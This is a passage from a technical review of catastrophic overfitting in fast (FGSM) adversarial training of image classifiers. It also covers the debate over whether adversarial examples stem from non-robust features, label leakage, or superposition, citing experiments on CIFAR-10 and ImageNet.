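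| Digit (Shah and colleagues) | about 255 levels between stroke and background | 77 levels everywhere | no | the network uses only the digit |
| Digit (Tao and colleagues) | the same | 255 levels in the digit half, none in the photograph | yes | the network uses the photograph |
| Background (Moayeri and colleagues) | a whole scene | Euclidean length of up to 5, or up to 8 levels everywhere | rarely | reliance increases with Euclidean attacks, with mixed results for per-pixel ones |
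| Tint (Moayeri and colleagues) | about 64 levels in one channel | test images only, after ordinary training | not with the usual budgets | robust accuracy rises while the tint stays reliable |

An ImageNet picture of the usual size has about 150,000 pixel values, so a Euclidean budget of 5, spread evenly, changes each value by only about three levels out of 256. That is far too little to turn a forest into a lake.

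Raising the attacker's budget is not a practical way to remove a strong cue. To cancel the 64-level tint, an attacker would need to lower red and raise green by 32 levels each, and training with a budget that large makes networks too inaccurate to be useful, as in the ADVIN experiments. An attack restricted to shifting the colour of the whole image would cancel the tint without disturbing the shapes, much as Tao and colleagues' attack overwrites the digit without changing the photograph. But designing such an attack requires knowing that the tint is the cue.

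## Whether failure on unmodified images has the same cause

FGSM training also collapses on unmodified images, so an account based on inserted patterns has to explain those failures too. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues think theirs does, and call features "the most likely cause of CO in general" (CO is catastrophic overfitting). One of their arguments is that GradAlign and N-FGSM, which prevent the collapse on unmodified images, also prevent it on images with inserted patterns. This is weak evidence, because both methods keep the loss surface smooth enough for FGSM and should help regardless of what made it curve. Experiments that alter ordinary images, or examine the internals of networks that collapsed on them, are more informative.

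### Removing fine detail

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues removed the high frequencies from CIFAR-10 and trained networks on the filtered images:

| Training attack and budget | Clean accuracy, original images | Clean accuracy, filtered images | Robust accuracy, original images | Robust accuracy, filtered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 8/255 | 85.6% | 81.1% | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 80.9% | 80.3% | 50.6% | 49.7% |
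| FGSM, 16/255 | 76.3% | 78.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 16/255 | 68.0% | 66.9% | 29.2% | 28.4% |

At 8/255, filtering prevented the collapse, and FGSM training came within three points of PGD training. Filtering lowered the robust accuracy of PGD training by less than one point, so fine detail is of little use to a robust network. The earlier experiment with filtered test images showed that ordinary networks rely on it heavily. Fine detail therefore looks like a natural counterpart of the inserted pattern, since it is easy to use but too weak to survive an attack.

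At 16/255, filtering made no difference. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggest that some features that are robust to an attack of 8/255 are not robust to one of 16/255, so the larger budget adds non-robust features at lower frequencies. This fits their sweep over feature strengths, where training collapsed when the strength was close to the budget. But nobody can measure the strength of a natural feature, so this explanation could fit almost any result.

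The projection control from the same paper deleted the photographs' content along ten low-frequency patterns, and that also seems to have prevented the collapse at 8/255. Fine detail and broad areas of light and dark can hardly both be the one easy feature responsible. Training on unmodified images is stable at 6/255, so perhaps 8/255 is only slightly above the largest safe budget and many different changes to the data are enough to make it safe. Training on filtered images at several budgets between 8/255 and 16/255 would show how far the filter raises the limit.

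Aliasing could also explain the result at 8/255. It occurs when layers that shrink an image turn fine detail into false coarse patterns. Grabinski and colleagues had suggested that it causes the collapse, and filtering the photographs would reduce it too. However, their remedy, a low-pass filter inside the network, also failed at 16/255 when Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tried it.

### Curvature on ordinary photographs

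Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also tracked curvature on unmodified CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 and saw the same sequence as on images with synthetic features. Curvature rose at a similar rate under FGSM and PGD during the first epochs. It then levelled off under PGD, but under FGSM it shot up just as accuracy on the training attack jumped.

The explosion in curvature does little to identify the cause, because FGSM fails only when the loss is far from linear, so every explanation of the collapse has to include a rise in curvature. The early rise under PGD is more useful evidence because it means that learning to resist attacks also increases curvature on ordinary photographs, before any collapse. This agrees with the second step of the proposed mechanism, but it does not show that curvature rises because the network combines easy features with complex ones.

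### A label hidden in the perturbation

In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2023) propose a different source for the easy feature. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. If the network learns to use this information, the attack helps the network instead of misleading it. They call this self-fitting because the network fits a signal it produced itself.

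He and colleagues tested this by giving FGSM random labels. If a picture of a dog is labeled "ship", FGSM computes a perturbation that should make the network less likely to predict "ship". A network without self-fitting should therefore predict "ship" less often than the 10% expected from guessing. They trained a ResNet18 on unmodified CIFAR-10, and after the collapse it predicted the random label for more than 90% of the training images at a perturbation budget of 16/255, and for about 40% at 8/255.

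This result also helps explain why a collapsed network is so easy to fool. An attacker who wants the network to answer "ship" can compute the FGSM perturbation for that label, which stays within the budget. At 16/255, this would work on about nine images in ten. At 8/255, it would work on fewer than half, while PGD fools the network on nearly all images, so the result only partly explains PGD's success at that budget.

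Self-fitting has a close formal connection to the inserted-feature experiments. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues train on images of the form $x + \beta\,v(y)$. FGSM training uses images of the form

$$x + \varepsilon\, s(x, y)$$

where $s(x,y)$ consists of +1s and −1s and depends on the label. FGSM thus adds a label-dependent pattern whose strength equals the attack budget, which is roughly the strength at which an inserted pattern causes a collapse. But the two situations are not equivalent. An attack can weaken an inserted pattern, whereas nothing weakens a signal that arrives as part of the attack. The signal also changes as the weights change, and clean images do not contain it.

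In He and colleagues' run at 8/255, the collapsed network classified 99.3% of FGSM examples correctly but only 75.9% of clean images. Something in the perturbation must be helping it, because if FGSM had merely stopped working after the collapse, the network would effectively have been training on clean photographs and should have done equally well on both. Not every run shows this gap. In the 16/255 run from Zhao and colleagues' paper on backdoors, a collapsed network scored 80.8% on clean test images and 76.6% under FGSM.

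The timing also casts doubt on self-fitting as the original cause. In He and colleagues' runs, accuracy on the random labels kept rising gradually after robustness was lost. The network may therefore learn to use the perturbation to predict labels mainly because FGSM has already stopped fooling it.

Two other papers support the idea that the perturbations carry a label. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* (2025) reports that, after a collapse, label information in the perturbations of some images transfers to other images and makes the network much more likely to give the intended label, so the signal is partly independent of the image. Zhao and colleagues' penalty, which pushes perturbations away from the average for their class, also prevented the collapse on CIFAR-100 at 16/255. Final accuracy under ten-step PGD was 16.6%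 with the penalty and 0.0% without it.

Zhao and colleagues found that FGSM perturbations for images of the same class were less alike than PGD perturbations, even though the network's predictions on them were more uniform. This seems to conflict with a shared signal, but a weak shared component could be almost invisible in such a comparison. If every perturbation in a class agrees with a fixed pattern at 55% of the 3,072 pixel values, rather than the 50% expected by chance, any two of them agree with each other at only 50.5%. At a budget of 8/255, however, averaging over the whole pattern gives a signal of 0.8 levels, more than five times the chance variation. The photograph would interfere with this signal, though less so in fine detail, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values.

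### Where the shortcut sits in the network

If a collapsed network uses the perturbation to classify images, some part of it must detect the perturbation. He and colleagues examined the first layer's 64 channels, each of which applies one filter to the image. After the collapse, a few channels varied far more across images than before, and many others were almost inactive. Switching off the most variable channel cut accuracy under FGSM from 99.3% to 13.0% but hardly changed clean accuracy. In a network that had not collapsed, doing the same lowered FGSM accuracy by only 2.6 points. The most variable channels also tended to respond to high frequencies, like the noise-amplifying filter that Andriushchenko and Flammarion found in their toy network.

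Removing the channel did not restore robustness. The published table lists a change of −2.2 points in PGD accuracy, which is impossible for a network that started at 0.1%, so accuracy presumably rose to about 2.3%. Robustness returned quickly when He and colleagues resumed training without the channel, but the network collapsed again after some epochs. The channel therefore explains the high accuracy under FGSM much better than the lost robustness.

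Lin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a PreActResNet-18 that collapsed at a budget of 16/255. They attribute the collapse to dependence on "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which protect a network only from one-step attacks. After the collapse, the largest singular values in the early layers, which measure how strongly a layer can amplify its input, were nearly three times as large as before. Removing the largest 10% of the weights in the first five layers lowered accuracy under FGSM by 22 points. Removing large weights from the last layers had a smaller effect, and removing small weights had almost none.

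Lin and colleagues say that removing these weights restores robustness, but PGD accuracy rose only to 2.65%, which is worse than guessing. The collapsed network's accuracy against FGSM was also only about 26% before they removed any weights. Their better evidence is that a training method, LAP, prevents the collapse. LAP perturbs the weights during training, most strongly in the early layers, to keep stable shortcuts from forming.

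Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Overfitting*, tried to prevent and to cause a collapse on unmodified images. They compared a ResNet18's internal responses to an image with and without the attack, and found that a few channels accounted for most of the difference after a collapse. At an attack budget of 12/255, penalizing these differences at one point in the network prevented the collapse, but penalizing them at any of four other points did not. At 8/255, where their training method was normally stable, rewarding large differences in selected channels caused a collapse.

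This intervention is the closest equivalent to inserting a feature without changing the data. But it acts on the network's responses, so it cannot show which features of the photographs normally lead to those responses. The network's collapse is also not very surprising, since training rewards it for reacting strongly to perturbations.

Zhao and colleagues infer that an attack on a collapsed network leaves most of the information about the photograph intact and causes errors by activating a few channels that outweigh the rest. When they switched those channels off, the network classified many of the attacked images correctly. However, they had designed the attacks for the complete network, so this result does not show that the reduced network would resist attacks designed for it.

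Later work by the same group suggests that unusually large weights are involved. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty that multiplies a weight's deviation from its layer's average size by

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\text{deviation}}{\text{average size}} - 10\right)$$

The multiplier is 0.007 when the deviation is five times the average and 7.4 when it is twelve times the average, so the penalty affects very few weights. With this penalty, FGSM training with a random start stayed stable in all three runs at 16/255 and ended with 36.2% accuracy under ten-step PGD, compared with 0.0% without it. An ordinary penalty on all weights did not prevent the loss of robustness.

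Large weights may matter because a network has to strongly amplify a signal of only a few brightness levels to detect it. The same amplification would make the network sensitive to an attacker's small changes. This would be true whether the signal is a faint pattern in the photographs or a label hidden in the perturbation, so the success of the penalty does not show which one the network uses.

It is less clear that the shortcut is in one part of the network. Pan compared a network's weights before and after a collapse, then restored the 20% of the layers' weight arrays that had changed most to their earlier values. This raised accuracy under PGD from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. Pan concludes that the damage is spread across the network. Much of the change was in the later stages, whereas Lin and colleagues found the most distortion in the early layers. Both findings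 can be right, because the later stages of a ResNet18 contain over 90% of its weights, and a small change in an early layer affects every layer after it.

He and colleagues' training settings may also have concentrated the effect. According to the *Supplementary Material for Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023), they turned off weight decay, which normally keeps weights small, to make the collapse reproducible. Without weight decay, a single channel can probably become dominant more easily.

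### Collapse as a weak form of unlearnable data

Zhao and colleagues use the backdoor comparison to link collapse to inserted features. In a standard backdoor attack, the attacker also relabels the images that carry the trigger, while unlearnable examples keep their correct labels. Zhao and colleagues argue that a collapsed network learns FGSM perturbations much as other networks learn the noise in unlearnable examples, and that collapse is a weak version of unlearnable data.

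The case for a shared cause has been called weak mainly because of clean accuracy. Networks trained on strong unlearnable data classify ordinary images barely better than chance, while collapsed networks usually remain moderately or even very accurate. But clean accuracy rose when Zhao and colleagues shrank the perturbations in unlearnable data, so weak enough perturbations can produce accuracy similar to that of collapsed networks.

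They then tested whether their penalty on large weights, designed to prevent collapse, would help against unlearnable data. They used perturbations shared by a whole class and no adversarial training except in the comparison column:

| Size of the perturbation | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Ordinary training with the weight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 17.5% | 87.0% | 86.7% |
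| 6/255 | 10.1% | 86.9% | 86.5% |
| 8/255 | 9.9% | 86.3% | 46.6% |

For small perturbations, the penalty matched adversarial training in accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images and took less than half as long. This result shows that ordinary training needs unusually large weights to learn a faint class pattern, just as FGSM training seems to need them to collapse. The penalty helped much less for a perturbation of 8/255, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that a network can learn a stronger pattern without such weights.

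The shared remedy is good evidence that the two kinds of failure involve similar changes to the weights, but weaker evidence that they have the same cause. In unlearnable data, the pattern is present from the first batch and the network learns it almost immediately. When FGSM training uses ordinary images, the network is robust for many epochs before it fails, and any trigger has to develop from the network's own gradients. The comparison with unlearnable data does not explain why a trigger would develop at that point.

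Further training on clean images also reverses the collapse temporarily. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, one epoch on clean images after a collapse allowed FGSM training to become robust again, with a final accuracy of 34.4% under ten-step PGD. This fits the backdoor account, because clean images contain no perturbation and the network has to use the photograph. But Zhao and colleagues note that collapse tends to return, so its cause is still present once FGSM training resumes.

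### Features that several classes share

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* studies the collapse by examining the features that a network loses. In it, Wei, Guo and Wang measured how much different classes rely on the same features. A network's last layer computes each class's score by adding up contributions from many internal features. For each class, they averaged these contributions over attacked test images. They then computed the cosine similarity between every pair of classes and added up the positive values. They counted each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes twice, so the maximum total is 90.

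| Network | Score | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step training at 8/255, best checkpoint | 25.6 | 47.8% |
| Multi-step training at 8/255, end of training | 9.0 | 42.5% |
| FGSM training, after the collapse | 2.1 | near 0% |

Wei, Guo and Wang argue that forgetting shared features underlies both robust overfitting and catastrophic overfitting. In the multi-step case, they say, a wheel raises the score for "truck" in every picture of a car, so once the training loss is low, a network can reduce it further by ignoring wheels. Wheels would still help it rule out the other eight classes in new images.

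The table suggests that this cannot be the main reason for the collapse. In multi-step training, the score fell by almost two thirds, but robust accuracy fell by only about five points. A further drop in the score from 9.0 to 2.1 would have to account for the remaining 42 points. Wei, Guo and Wang also report that ordinary training produces much lower scores than adversarial training, though they measured those scores on clean images. A low score after the collapse may therefore just mean that FGSM no longer pushes the network to be robust. If so, the collapse causes the network to lose shared features, much as the network trained on marked images lost information about the photographs.

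### Drift that the training loss barely registers

Pan hardly mentions features in describing the same event. Pan saved the weights of a ResNet18 every 100 batches during plain FGSM training on unmodified CIFAR-10. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00.

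The training loss changed by at most 7.5% between the averaged and the collapsed weights, and was no lower at the collapsed weights. Pan concludes that the network "wandered sideways off a plateau", which seems to conflict with the idea that it learned a shortcut.

But the loss may be less flat than it seems. Pan followed the FastAT benchmark's training settings, which include strong label smoothing. This lowers the target for the correct class below 100% and spreads the remainder over the other classes. Under the usual definition, with a smoothing factor of 0.4, even a perfect network has a loss of about 1.44, while guessing among ten classes gives 2.30. If Pan's measurements include the smoothing, a 7.5% change from a loss of 1.8 is 0.135, about a sixth of the range between perfect prediction and guessing.

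The training gradient could also have moved the weights along this path even though the measured loss was flat. FGSM training treats the perturbation as fixed when it updates the weights, whereas Pan recomputed it at every point along the path. Both methods give the same slope if the attack finds the worst case. The slopes can differ for FGSM on a curved loss surface, where a small change in the weights can flip the sign of part of the perturbation and abruptly change the loss. Each update could therefore lower the loss on the current perturbations while the loss on recomputed perturbations stays about the same.

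Pan's attempted remedy suggests that there is such a push. The remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD drops more than eight points below its best value. Pan tested it on a one-step method with extra terms that keep the outputs for clean and perturbed images similar. That method collapsed in two of four runs without resets and in none of four with them. For plain FGSM training, resets did no better than keeping the best averaged checkpoint, and continuously pulling the weights towards the average ended with 0% robust accuracy. Pan explains that the drift in plain FGSM training has a "persistent bias" that eventually shifts the average too.

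Plain FGSM training is also the method Pan used when measuring the flat path, so the idea that the network wanders at random does not fit the runs that inspired it. An easy feature is a reasonable candidate for the source of a persistent bias. The seven-point rise in clean accuracy within 100 batches suggests that the network was starting to use information in the photographs that FGSM had previously made unhelpful. But Pan did not identify what the network learned, and the bias could also come from a part of the training procedure largely unrelated to features. Measuring how far individual weight updates point along the drift, with and without fine detail in the photographs, would help decide between these explanations.

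The drift and the shortcut can therefore both describe the same event. The drift is how the weights leave the robust region, and the shortcut is what the network learns once FGSM no longer penalises easy features. The two accounts differ on what starts the process. In the shortcut account, it is the attraction of easy features, whereas Pan's account needs only a lack of resistance to drift.

Pan also found warning signs in the last 3,000 batches, or about eight epochs, before the collapse. The variation in the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions grew by a factor of 150 to 280, and its fluctuations lasted longer. Systems close to a tipping point often behave this way. This suggests a gradual loss of stability, which fits the slow rise in curvature that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues observed and makes it less likely that a single unlucky update causes the collapse.

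The photographs affect the order in which robustness disappears. About 16% of the initially robust validation images became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. The network had tended to classify these images with a small margin. The order in which images failed had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the order in a second, independently trained network. This effect may only mean that some photographs are harder than others.

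*Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (Gui, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) also emphasises differences between training examples. It attributes the collapse to an imbalance between the inner optimisation, which finds the perturbation, and the outer one, which trains the weights, and reports that training loss correlates with collapse. Its remedy includes treating examples differently according to their loss. This imbalance is compatible with either a shortcut or a drift, since in both cases the network changes in a way the attack cannot keep up with.

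### How common collapse still is

The FastAT benchmark by Pan and Yao gives the best overview of how often current methods collapse on unmodified images. It covers 21 training methods, including two versions of PGD training, on three datasets at a budget of 8/255, with three runs of each method. Pan identified 11 collapsed runs on CIFAR-10 and 9 on CIFAR-100 from its published training curves. If these all came from the 19 fast methods, about one run in five collapsed on CIFAR-10 and one in six on CIFAR-100.

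The true number of collapses on CIFAR-100 may be higher, because Pan's definition requires accuracy under PGD to drop by more than 30 points in one epoch, and many networks on CIFAR-100 never reach 30%.

The benchmark's final scores conceal many of these failures, because they come from averaged weights at the best checkpoint of each run. In 7 of the 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs, the averaged weights never collapsed. In all 9 of the CIFAR-100 runs they did, between 1 and 29 epochs after the raw weights. Accuracy under AutoAttack, with the standard deviation over three runs, was as follows for some of the methods:

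| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% ± 0.2 | 26.9% ± 0.2 | 19.8% ± 0.2 |
| LIET | 50.0% ± 0.2 | 26.6% ± 0.1 | 19.9% ± 0.1 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.9% ± 0.1 | 26.3% ± 0.2 | 19.6% ± 0.1 |
| GradAlign | 48.0% ± 0.6 | 25.4% ± 0.1 | 17.9% ± 0.2 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% ± 0.4 | 24.9% ± 0.5 | 18.8% ± 0.1 |
| NuAT | 50.1% ± 0.2 | 14.4% ± 3.3 | 10.2% ± 0.4 |
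| FGSM with a random start | 43.1% ± 5.3 | 21.4% ± 2.2 | 16.3% ± 0.7 |
| FGSM | 37.3% ± 0.3 | 16.6% ± 0.5 | 14.9% ± 3.8 |
| ELLE | 32.5% ± 25.3 | 21.2% ± 2.4 | 18.8% ± 0.2 |

LIET and FGSM-PGI come close to PGD training on all three datasets, take less than half as long, and vary little between runs. LIET, the method from *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination*, removes possible label information from the perturbations during training. Its success is consistent with such information causing the collapse. But FGSM-PGI does almost as well by starting each attack from earlier perturbations and keeping the network's predictions consistent, so the ranking is also compatible with other explanations.

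NuAT penalises differences between a network's outputs for clean and perturbed images. It has the highest score of any one-step method on CIFAR-10 but does badly on the two harder datasets. So a method that is stable on CIFAR-10 can fail on other photographs with the same perturbation budget. This is further evidence that the data matter, although the networks and the number of classes also differ.

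Larger perturbation budgets remain difficult. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues found that GradAlign and FGSM with a random start collapsed, while ZeroGrad, NuAT and their own weight penalty remained stable. Even the stable methods had at most about 22% accuracy under AutoAttack at the end of training. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new method that adjusts the training signal for each image and is meant to limit the learning of spurious correlations.

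## What an experiment on altered data can show about causes

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues showed that inserting a suitable feature into the training data can make FGSM training collapse. Concluding that such features cause the collapse in general requires a further inference, because that claim also covers unaltered images. Ilyas and colleagues made a similar inference when they rebuilt CIFAR-10 to explain why adversarial examples exist. They studied the vulnerability of ordinarily trained networks rather than the failure of adversarial training, but the dispute that followed is the best-documented one about what altered data can prove.

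### A training set with only robust features

Ilyas and colleagues wanted a training set from which a network could learn only robust features. They started with an adversarially trained network and recorded the output $g(x)$ of its penultimate layer for each training image $x$. They then took a different, randomly chosen image and changed its pixels by gradient descent to solve

$$\min_{x_r}\; \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$$

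The resulting image $x_r$ received the label of $x$. If $x$ shows a dog and the random image shows a truck, the procedure changes the truck picture until the robust network responds to it much as it does to the dog. Features that the robust network does not use should stay roughly as they were in the truck picture. These features carry no information about the label, because the truck picture was chosen at random.

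Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on these images without attacks and tested it on ordinary photographs. The budgets below limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation. Changing every pixel value by about 2.3 brightness levels gives a length of 0.5.

| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
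| Ordinary | ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | PGD | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Rebuilt with a robust network | ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Rebuilt with an ordinary network | ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data therefore made ordinary training produce a partly robust network. The control in the last row used the same rebuilding procedure with a non-robust network and gave almost no robustness, so the procedure does not create robustness by itself. The images also do not simply encode the weights of the network that produced them, since the results were similar for other architectures.

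The new network was still far less robust than one trained with PGD. Part of the gap comes from the mismatch between rebuilt and ordinary images. At a budget of 0.25, robust accuracy was 62.5% on rebuilt test images but about 48% on ordinary ones.

### A training set that looks mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set in which only non-robust features match the labels. They used PGD to add a perturbation of length at most 0.5 to each image until an ordinary network assigned it to a different target class, then labelled the image with that class. A picture of a dog might now carry faint frog features and the label "frog", though a person would still see a dog and consider the label a mistake.

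One version of the experiment used a random target class for each image. The other shifted every class to the next one, so all dogs were labeled "frog" and all frogs were labeled "horse". The shifted version is the harder test because the visible content of the images is consistently paired with the wrong label. A network that learned what dogs look like from these images would classify an ordinary dog as a frog.

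Networks trained on these images still recognised many ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.3% with random targets and 43.7% with shifted ones. On a simplified ImageNet with nine broad classes, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the shifted version with perturbations from a robust network. Those perturbations should contain few non-robust features. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images fell to 5.8%, and the new network gave the shifted answer on 65.5% of them. A network trained with perturbations from an ordinary network had given the shifted answer on 16.2%. The non-robust features in the ordinary network's perturbations had therefore affected the trained network's answers more than the visible content did.

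Ilyas and colleagues concluded from these experiments that networks are vulnerable as "a direct result" of relying on features that also predict the label in new images. In a footnote, they accepted that this vulnerability could also have other causes.

### Adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for adversarial examples that contain no useful features. Ordinary PGD follows the gradient towards the target class, so it tends to add real features of that class. Nakkiran's attack on a network $f$ instead lowers a combined loss:

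$$L\big(f(x'),\, y_{\text{target}}\big) + \mathbb{E}_i\Big[L\big(f_i(x'),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x'$ is the perturbed image, $y$ is its true label, and the $f_i$ are ten other networks trained on the same task. The attack searches for a perturbation that makes $f$ classify the image as "frog" while the other ten still classify it as "dog". Real frog features would tend to make all eleven networks output "frog", so the attack has to exploit a weakness specific to $f$.

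Nakkiran tested whether these examples fooled a newly trained network, and then repeated the shifted-label experiment with them. The results for a per-pixel budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 were:

| Attack | Fools its own network | Fools a new network | After training on the examples: correct answers | After training on the examples: shifted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
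| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's adversarial examples almost always fooled the network they were made to fool, but a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about the target class. It instead learned to match the visible content to the shifted labels. Adversarial examples can therefore exist without useful non-robust features.

The PGD row also qualifies the original result. Ilyas and colleagues' network relied mostly on the non-robust features, while Nakkiran's relied mostly on the visible content. The two experiments used different networks and budgets, so the preference for non-robust features seems to depend on details like these. But the PGD perturbations did contain something useful, because 23.7% is well above the 10% expected from guessing, even though the visible content pointed to the wrong class.

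Nakkiran also constructed data without any non-robust features. Each image is all black or all white, apart from slight pixel noise, and one label in ten is wrong. Pixel values are near −1 or +1, so a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped almost every test prediction. The network had been robust after one epoch, before it memorised the wrong labels.

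This experiment also alters the data, but the harm comes from wrong labels rather than an easy feature. Someone who saw only the vulnerable network could not tell which of the two had made it vulnerable.

### What the original team conceded

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, who had created the rebuilt datasets, replied to Nakkiran and other critics in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). They said they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that the dataset is the only cause. They argued that fixing bugs will not remove adversarial examples as long as networks also learn useful, non-robust features.

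They thought Nakkiran's examples supported their account. If different networks learn similar non-robust features, perturbations that use those features should both fool other networks and be good training material. Nakkiran's perturbations had neither property, which fits that pattern.

This defence is reasonable, but it defends a weaker claim than "a direct result". The experiments show that non-robust features can cause vulnerability and that standard attacks exploit them. Nakkiran's attack is designed to avoid useful features, so its success shows that bugs exist but not how often an ordinary attack relies on them. Neither side measured what share of the vulnerability comes from each source.

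### Robust features in the mislabelled images

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, raised a different problem. The mislabelled dataset was meant to link images to their new labels only through non-robust features, but a perturbation can also slightly strengthen robust ones.

Engstrom and colleagues explain this with a single robust feature that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker who can change it by 0.1. If labels are random, the feature is initially unrelated to them. The attack moves it by 0.1 towards each new label, which creates a weak but consistent correlation. If all cats are relabelled as dogs and all dogs as cats, the feature is fully opposed to the new labels. The attack only weakens this from −1 to −0.9, so the network still learns to associate the feature with the wrong class.

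Goh measured the leakage by training a linear classifier on only ten linear features that are provably robust. With random targets, the classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. Goh compares this with 88%, but Ilyas and colleagues report 63.3% for this version of CIFAR-10. Chance accuracy is 10%, so leaked features could account for at least a quarter of the accuracy above chance. The true share may be higher, because a deep network could find robust features that a linear classifier misses.

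Goh's classifier reached 6.8% accuracy in the version with shifted targets, which is below chance. Leakage therefore doesn't explain the 43.7% accuracy in that version, and Goh agrees that non-robust features probably account for most of it.

The shifted version also helps to rule out mixtures of robust features and useless noise, which the formal definition allows and Goh (2019) describes in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*. Engstrom and colleagues reply that an attack on such a mixture would change only the noise, leaving the robust part paired with the wrong label. A network trained on it would then fail on ordinary images. Their networks did not fail, so the mislabelled images must have contained more than such mixtures.

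### Are the features real?

Predicting a label is weak evidence that a feature is real. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that even a meaningless backdoor trigger can do it. They argue that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn in other ways.

The researchers rebuilt CIFAR-10 as Ilyas and colleagues had, once with a robust network and once with an ordinary one. They then trained networks on the results using ordinary classification and three methods that need no labels: matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They trained a linear classifier on each network's outputs and compared its accuracy with that of the same method on ordinary images. In the worst case across the four methods, networks kept 79% of their normal accuracy when they learned from robust features,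 but only 31% when they learned from non-robust ones.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training, but such shortcuts can still make ordinary classifiers vulnerable. A network trained without labels is unlikely to learn a faint pattern that is useful mainly for predicting the label, even if ordinary classifiers do learn it.

Their robustness tests are a more direct challenge. After ordinary training on the images rebuilt with a robust network, accuracy under AutoAttack was 18.9% at a Euclidean budget of 0.5, close to the 21.9% that Ilyas and colleagues reported. Under a per-pixel budget of 4/255, which allows perturbations with nearly twice the Euclidean length, accuracy in the same comparison was at most about 12%. Networks that learned from such images without labels had almost no robustness. Restricting the data to robust features therefore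 does not reliably produce a robust network.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) considers the question philosophically. It accepts that the features predict labels in new, natural data, so they are not just quirks of one training set. It calls for a theory of when such patterns count as artifacts.

### A cause inside the network

More recent experiments suggest a cause that doesn't depend on misleading features in the data. A network can represent a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. If it has more features than the layer has dimensions, some directions must overlap, and a change in one feature then affects how the network detects others. Researchers call this superposition.

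Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea on synthetic data in which they knew every feature. Each input lists the evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. A linear network has to pass this information through a narrow layer. Because the rule for the correct answer is known, the researchers could check whether a perturbation had fooled the network or changed that answer.

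Suppose a network represents four classes in two dimensions, with A opposite C and B opposite D, so that evidence for C counts against A. If the evidence is 0.6 for A, 0.5 for B and zero for the others, the network correctly chooses A. If an attacker then adds 0.2 to the evidence for C, A still has the most evidence, but its score falls to 0.4, below B's 0.5, and the network chooses B.

When the layer had one dimension per class, Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. In narrower layers, robust accuracy fell steadily as more classes shared the same dimensions. PGD perturbations closely matched the directions predicted from this overlap, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97.

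Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, used a network that compresses 100 known features into 20 units and then reconstructs them. Vulnerability generally rose with the amount of superposition, apart from a dip where features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training also reduced superposition, and in the models they compared in detail, overlap between features was about twice as large without it.

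Extending these results to real networks is also difficult. Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, but they had no way to change it directly in a ResNet18, so they could not measure how much it contributes. Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer to vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, overlap in the last layer predicted the structure of attacks with a correlation of 0.89, but clean accuracy was only 58.7%. With ten dimensions, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Strong weight decay raised the correlation again without a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but may not be necessary.

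### Tests for a causal claim

Suppose FGSM training collapses on a hospital's chest X-rays. The engineers suspect that the cause is faint stripes left by one scanner, which is in the emergency department and is therefore used mostly on patients with pneumonia. Several experiments could support their suspicion, and each would establish something different.

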